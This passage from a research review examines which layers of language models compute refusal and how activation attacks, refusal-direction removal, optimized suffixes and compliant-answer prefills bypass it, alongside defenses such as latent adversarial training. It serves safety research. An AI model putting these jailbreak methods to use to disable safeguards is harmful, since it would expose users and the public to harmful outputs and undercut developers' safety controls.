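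Two controls help locate the effect. Across three models, restoring late MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the shift in the refusal score, while restoring attention at the same layers removed at most 19% and sometimes increased the shift. Restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also reduced the shift, but by less. In Llama, this blocked 49% of the shift, compared with 64% for the selected MLPs. In Gemma, it was nearly as effective as restoring the selected MLPs, so many of that model's late layers seem able to produce the shift.

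In a held-out test on Llama-3.1-8B, the selection procedure chose attention in layers 10 to 17 and MLPs in layers 22 and 23. Random attacks on that model work best at the upper edge of this attention band, after attention has gathered the evidence of harm and before the late MLPs have turned it into a refusal. The vulnerable layers would then mainly pass this evidence on rather than compute the refusal. However, the exact boundary isn't stable, since the attention band in the main experiment ended by layer 13.

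*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives attention a larger role. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a refusal direction estimated from attention outputs worked as a defense, while one estimated from the accumulated residual stream degenerated. Once the direction was fixed, however, steering along it in the attention outputs or the residual stream reduced attack success about equally, so here too the best place to estimate the direction was not clearly the best place to apply it.

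### The best layer to steer, far below the layer that writes

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports the widest gap between where refusal is controlled and where it is written. The study used Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. A gradient-based estimate attributed nearly all the net writing of refusal to layer 18, where the MLP experts pushed toward refusal and attention pushed against it almost as strongly.

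They then added a harm direction, a fixed vector, at each generation step to make the model refuse harmful requests it had been answering. This worked in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The best layer was ten layers below the one that produces the refusal. A random vector of the same length worked about 13% of the time. A direction computed from refused and answered requests hardly worked, even though it separated the two groups well.

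At every layer, the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Adding the harm direction once at layer 10 made refusal words more likely for a few layers, but the effect vanished by the output. Only adding it at every step produced refusals, which suggests that this reasoning model builds up the refusal while it generates text. These interventions all increase refusal, and the success of an attack that removes it could depend on layer depth differently.

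*Knowing without Acting* (2026) seems to contradict this, because even a very large increase in harm recognition did not trigger refusals. The inputs may explain the difference. That study steered the model on ambiguous requests that broke no rule, whereas Kompella and Mahajan used harmful ones. Their harm vector caused refusals on only 4% of harmless requests. Kwon similarly found that adding a harm direction during the answer restored refusal for 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for a random direction, but caused refusals on only 12% of harmless ones. A harm signal may trigger refusal only when something else about the request supports it.

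Refusal itself may have further stages. In Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that features for harmful content and features for questions about the model itself had the most distinct effects at layer 20. Removing the content features at layer 31 instead changed the wording from first-person refusals to third-person warnings. Token position also matters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites earlier work in which models represented harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at later positions.

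### Why studies disagree about the important layers

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, list earlier studies that point to low, middle or deep layers, and attribute the disagreement to small samples. They analyzed 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer model, and found that jailbreak prompts shifted hidden states most in the low and middle layers. But a jailbreak prompt changes the text, so the shift starts at the lowest layer. Its size at each layer measures how differently the model represents a request with and without the jailbreak, and the layer with the largest shift isn't necessarily where refusal is computed.

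They also pushed hidden states in random directions and recorded the distance at which refusal dropped fastest. This distance increased with depth, which they interpret as a safety boundary that expands in deeper layers. However, they measured absolute distance, and hidden states grow larger with depth, which could explain some or all of the deep layers' apparent robustness.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, traced refusal to even earlier layers. They removed runs of consecutive layers until a model answered harmful requests, then counted how often each layer appeared in those runs. The most frequent were layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Almost no later layers seemed to take part in the defense.

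Deleting layers identifies steps that have no backup. In the toy model, an experimenter can delete any seven of the 11 writing layers and the score is still 4, but deleting the one early layer that detects harm ends refusal. Zhao and colleagues' search also began near the bottom of the stack and stopped at the first deletion that worked, which may have favored early layers. They then retrained the early layers they had identified, together with layers 13 to 15, so that the last three layers would decode to safe answers. This reduced the average success of five prompt-based attacks on Mistral-7B to 11.3%. As with the edited facts, the success of the defense isn't good evidence of where refusal had been computed.

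The useful layer also varies for attacks that search over wording. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) replaced words with synonyms to move a prompt's hidden state toward those of harmless prompts, and chose the target layer for each model by trial.

The newest of these disagreements comes from models that can stop before their final layer. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added exits to 32-layer Llama models after layers 15, 18 and 21. Each exit has an extra layer trained to imitate the full model's output. For each exit, they optimized a text suffix on 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks.

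In Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded on 36% and 46% of requests in the two benchmarks at the first exit, and on 44% and 54% at full depth. In Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 4% and 2% at the first exit, on at most 12% at the next two exits, and on 28% in both benchmarks at full depth. Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that vulnerability is spread across the layers in Llama-2 and concentrated in the later layers in Llama-3. They tested nothing between layer 21 and full depth. With 50 requests, the standard error of the 28% rate is about 6 points, so the overall increase in Llama-3 is probably real, but the differences among its early exits are uncertain.

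Attacks on early exits test something different from single-layer attacks, because the suffix changes the text that every layer processes. A low success rate at layer 15 could mean that the exit refuses well or that it can't write a useful harmful answer. Llama-3's first exit scored 31% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model scored 62%. The later exits matched the full model on MMLU but still did worse on other tests. In Llama-2, where attack success changed little, MMLU scores ranged only from 37% to 41%. If Llama-3 computed refusal only in its last layers, an early exit should refuse less, unless its extra layer had learned to imitate the refusals.

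### An experiment that could decide

The readings make different predictions that could be tested on a single safety-trained model. An experimenter could apply four kinds of perturbation after each layer, all of the same relative size: an optimized one, one along the refusal direction, a random one, and one intended to change an unrelated choice, such as the language of the answer. During each successful attack, the experimenter would replace the outputs of a chosen group of later attention or MLP components with their outputs from the unattacked run, and check whether refusal returned.

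If the most vulnerable layers compute refusal, every kind of attack on refusal should peak in success at about the same depth, and the unrelated choice should be most vulnerable at a different depth. Attacks on layers just before the peak should fail once the experimenter restores the outputs of the layers around the peak. If the most vulnerable layers only pass on a harm signal, restoring a later group of MLPs should bring refusal back, and the peak should move when the attacker targets the refusal signal instead of the harm signal. If they are merely easy to disturb, the unrelated choice should be most vulnerable at the same depth as refusal.

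The experimenter would have to restore layers in groups. If an attacker removes the toy model's harm signal before layer 10, restoring one writing layer raises the score only to 1, and the model doesn't refuse until four are restored. The experimenter would use Weng and colleagues' random layers to check whether the chosen group has a greater effect than other layers, and Kwon's harmless states to check whether any replacement has the same effect. Testing 32 layers, four perturbations, 10 restored groups and 100 requests would require 128,000 answers, about three times as many as Gu and colleagues generated for their main layer sweep.

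## What happens when models are trained against attacks at chosen layers

Training a model against attacks can also show where refusal is weak. A developer can train the model to keep refusing while its hidden states are attacked at one layer, then repeat the attack at every layer. If the weakness was specific to the trained layer, attacks there should stop working and attacks at other layers should succeed as often as before. If every attack exploits the same weak mechanism in later layers, training at one layer should protect many others. If each layer has its own weakness, an attacker can switch to the next-weakest layer.

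Researchers have run only parts of this experiment, because most of them wanted to build a defense, not to locate a weakness.

### An inner search and an outer update

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alternates between attacking a model and repairing it. With the model cut into $f_l$ and $g_l$ at layer $l$ as before, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert d_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g_l(f_l(x_i)+d_i),\,y_i\big)$$

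where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for a request and $y_i$ for the answer the developer wants, such as a refusal. The loss $\mathcal L$ is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. In the inner step, the weights stay fixed while an optimizer searches for the perturbation, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. In the outer step, the perturbation stays fixed while training adjusts the weights to make the wanted answer likely again. The next inner search then starts against the updated model.

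Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above 0. A harmful request scores 2, a harmless one scores −1, and an attacker can lower any score by 3. For the model to refuse the harmful request even under attack, training must raise that request's score above 3. Training could do this by widening the gap between the two scores, or by adding 2 to both, which would make the model refuse the harmless request too. Developers therefore mix ordinary conversations into the training, and a low attack success rate means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests.

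Training a model against attacks at one layer doesn't protect all other layers equally. Within a single forward pass, perturbing every position after layer 20 can reproduce the effect of any perturbation after layer 4, but a size-limited perturbation after layer 4 can't generally reproduce the effect of one after layer 20. Robustness at layer 20 should therefore extend to layer 4 attacks whose effect is within the size limit at layer 20, while robustness at layer 4 guarantees much less about layer 20.

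Early work trained against attacks at early layers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturbed layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, after trying different layers to see which gave the best results. They wanted to protect against problems the developer hadn't foreseen, such as hidden backdoors, rather than stop attackers who can edit hidden states, and they didn't test jailbreaks. Their choice of layer 4 is therefore not evidence that refusal was weakest there.

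Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted inner search, which looks for the perturbation that makes a specific harmful answer most likely. For jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own size limit. Perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. This fits a weakness spread across layers better than a local one, though four perturbations may simply make a stronger adversary.

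*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* still uses this recipe as a baseline, with perturbations at the embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 limited to a size of 6.0. Hidden states usually grow in norm with depth, so a fixed limit allows a larger perturbation relative to the hidden state at the embedding than at layer 24. This kind of training therefore probably strengthens the early layers most.

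### Compared with training on embeddings alone

Embedding-space adversarial training uses the same two steps but perturbs the input vectors. It takes much less compute than searching for adversarial text, and it also helps against text-based jailbreaks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why it helps. Newer variants mix in some text-based attacks or give difficult examples more weight, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

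Casper and colleagues found that LAT usually offered a better tradeoff between robustness and ordinary performance than either embedding training or random perturbations of the same length. But in text classification it beat embedding training by only about 1%, and embedding training did better in one of two tests of removing backdoors from Llama-2.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding LAT to embedding training improved average robustness with the same amount of compute. Embedding training alone had already brought the success rates of all six text-based attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat below 5%, so there was little left to improve. The team didn't test embedding training alone on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the gains there could come from either method.

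Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared the two methods more broadly. Across five models and six text-based attacks, the average attack success rate was 4.5% after embedding training and 2.1% after LAT. They also tested a hidden-state attack on four of the models by removing a refusal direction from the hidden states. They computed the direction once from average hidden states and once by optimization, and the last three columns of the table average the two results.

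| Model | Text attacks, embedding training | Text attacks, LAT | Direction removed, no defense | Direction removed, embedding training | Direction removed, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.8% | 1.3% | 65.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 92.5% | 6.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.4% | 3.3% | 92.0% | 0.8% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.6% | 3.2% | 52.0% | 12.5% | 0.3% |

LAT protected every model against text attacks better than embedding training did, but it protected three of the four less well when the attacker removed a direction from the hidden states. This is surprising because LAT trains on perturbed hidden states, while embedding training perturbs only the inputs. Over-refusal may explain part of the difference. The embedding-trained Llama-3-8B answered only 18% of 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 60% for the LAT version and 98% for the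 original. A model that refuses nearly everything alarming is hard to jailbreak by any method. But the two Gemma-2-2B versions answered 64% and 76% of these requests, and those rates are too close to explain the 46-point gap between the versions when a direction was removed.

Training models against perturbed embeddings hasn't fully secured the embeddings either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that optimized embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every defense it tested unless the attacker was restricted, for example to changing 112 of the 3,584 entries in each Gemma-2-9B embedding. The successful unrestricted attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings.

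### How refusal looks after training at layer 4

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues studied how LAT changes a model's internal representation of refusal in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one with embedding training, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each version, they computed a refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and removed it at every layer and position. They then counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

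| Version attacked | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When attacked with its own direction, the LAT model refused less often than the other models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack. Its refusal rate was only 3.5 points below the original model's, with a standard error of about 2.4, so that difference could be chance, but the gap between the LAT model and the embedding-trained version is far too large to be chance.

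In the last two columns, however, the LAT model refused most often when all three versions were attacked with the same direction. The direction computed from the LAT model was also the most damaging for every version. LAT seems to have made this model slightly harder to break with a given direction, while making it easier for an attacker to compute an effective one.

To see why, Abbas and colleagues took the differences between hidden states on paired harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of their variation lay along a few directions. The first two directions together accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model (54% and 20%), 54% in the original model, and 49% in the model after embedding training. The refusal signal became more concentrated with LAT, although they had expected perturbations during training to spread it over more directions.

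When a separate refusal direction was computed and removed at each layer, removal worked best at layer 14 in all three versions, ten layers after the layer where LAT applied its perturbations. In this model, training at an early layer did not noticeably change which layer was most vulnerable to this attack.

At layers 2 to 4, the attack on the LAT model produced an unusually large number of invalid answers, so a low refusal rate there would be a misleading sign of vulnerability. The perturbations at layer 4 might explain the invalid answers at that layer. Those at layers 2 and 3 are harder to explain because these layers come before the perturbation. The outer update can still change their weights, since the loss depends on every layer, and the new refusal direction at that depth may overlap with something the model needs to generate text. Abbas and colleagues do not establish the cause.

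### Random perturbations at fragile layers

Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT) comes closer to the experiment on depth because it uses data on which layers are weak. Gu and colleagues trained on 60% of the successful attacks in ASABench, which records the layer where each attack worked. For each case, they added a new random vector at that layer, with the same length as the hidden state, and trained the model to still give its original, safe answer. LAPT is much simpler than LAT because it has no inner search.

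The training was very short, at 20 steps and no more than about 160 examples. Gu and colleagues then blended the trained weights $\theta_a$ with the original weights $\theta_b$:

$$\theta = \lambda\theta_a + (1-\lambda)\theta_b$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test within 5 points of the original. Repeating the random attack on the held-out cases gave these results:

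| Model | Peak layer before | Peak layer after | Peak success before | Peak success after | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 19 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 17 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 27 | 14 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
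| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Peak success fell in all six models, which would happen one time in 64 if training had no effect. The size of each drop is less certain, because changing the random seed alone had moved peak success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 23 points, as much as training lowered it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.30. On 420 further AdvBench requests, its attack success rate also barely moved, from 45.5% to 44.5%, while Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 7.4% to 1.9%. But the final Llama model kept only a tenth of the weight change, compared with half in the other two safety-trained models, because keeping all of it would have reduced accuracy too much. Its small improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model with a broad plateau of weak layers is hard to repair.

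LAPT's success is also weak evidence of protection against optimized attacks. A random vector has only a small component along the gradient that an optimized attack would follow, and the positive and negative components cancel over many draws. To a first approximation, training on random vectors therefore does little to shrink that gradient. LAPT's perturbations are too large for this approximation to be accurate, so some protection may carry over. Gu and colleagues did not repeat their gradient attack after LAPT, although it had been much stronger than the random attack on the two larger safety-trained models.

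### What a moving peak can show

After training, the layer where attacks succeeded most often changed in every model. When attack success is similar across layers, small errors can determine which layer ranks highest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a plateau around layer 17, so such errors could explain why its peak moved to layer 14, even if the weakness itself had not moved.

The height of the new peak is more informative. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the success rate before training was above 0.5 at layer 9, the original peak, and at the nearest layers on either side. After training, the highest rate at any layer was 0.28, so attacks at all three layers must have become much less successful. If the weakness had been confined to layer 9, the neighboring layers would not have changed, and an attacker who moved one layer up or down would still have succeeded more than half the time. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct,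 the only model with a fairly distinct peak, the success rate at the layer just after the peak also fell, from 0.30 to at most 0.13.

This is evidence against a weakness in a single layer. But because the training cases came from many layers, LAPT may have repaired either several separate weaknesses or one that the layers share. To tell which, an experimenter would have to train against one layer only and measure how far the protection spreads.

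The most effective layer can also move without any gain in robustness. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model, as it was trained with R2D2, a defense that uses harmful requests with optimized text suffixes and updates the suffixes as the model changes. At several points in training, they searched for the layer whose harmful-minus-harmless direction best controlled refusal while barely affecting safe prompts. The best layer was 23 or 24 up to step 100, and layer 0 by step 250. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the best layer had moved to the early layers by step 50, but the model stayed much less robust than under R2D2.

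The move to layer 0 in the R2D2 model doesn't mean that refusal itself moved there. The best score fell from 1.84 to 1.13 between steps 100 and 250, and late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests. Removing a direction from those layers may have begun to change the model's behavior on safe prompts too much to meet the criterion. At step 500, removing the top three directions at the selected layer increased refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones from 23% to 97%.

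Lan and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when they were recomputed for the trained model. At step 250, suffixes prepared in advance succeeded 3.5% of the time and newly optimized ones 41.5%. At step 500, the rates were 25% and 61.3%. Only the model at step 50 resisted both, but it also refused every safe prompt in the over-refusal test and gave no helpful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests. LAPT's random vectors are newly drawn, but they aren't optimized against the trained model as the new suffixes were.

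### Training against the loss of a direction

Some defenses train models against removal of the refusal direction without searching for a weak layer. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* argues that removing this direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could apply, so it would take less compute than searching for that perturbation during training. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the direction at random layers and positions during training. In DeepRefusal, using one fixed direction for all layers balanced robustness and general ability better than using a separate direction for each layer.

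Removing an optimized direction can succeed more often than removing the usual one, the difference between average hidden states. When Coalson and Hong attacked a Llama-3-8B model trained with DeepRefusal, removing the optimized direction succeeded on 37.5% of harmful requests, compared with 16% for the usual direction.

Their own method tries to give the model several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction whose removal disables refusal, remove it along with all the earlier ones at every layer, and train the model to refuse anyway. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions after training raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a control version that removed just the newest direction in each round, attack success rose to 97%. The control model also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they evidently weren't independent.

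The content of the training data may also matter. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the weakness of the refusal direction in a small OLMo-2 model to refusals that all begin similarly, which concentrates the training gradients in a few directions. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings could spread the changes over more directions and make refusal harder to remove.

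Independent directions still don't protect against every attack. Removing a newly optimized direction from Coalson and Hong's Llama-3-8B stopped it from refusing 17% of requests, even though removing the ten directions used in training had almost no effect. Starting the response with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer made the same model comply with 83.5% to 87.5% of harmful requests.
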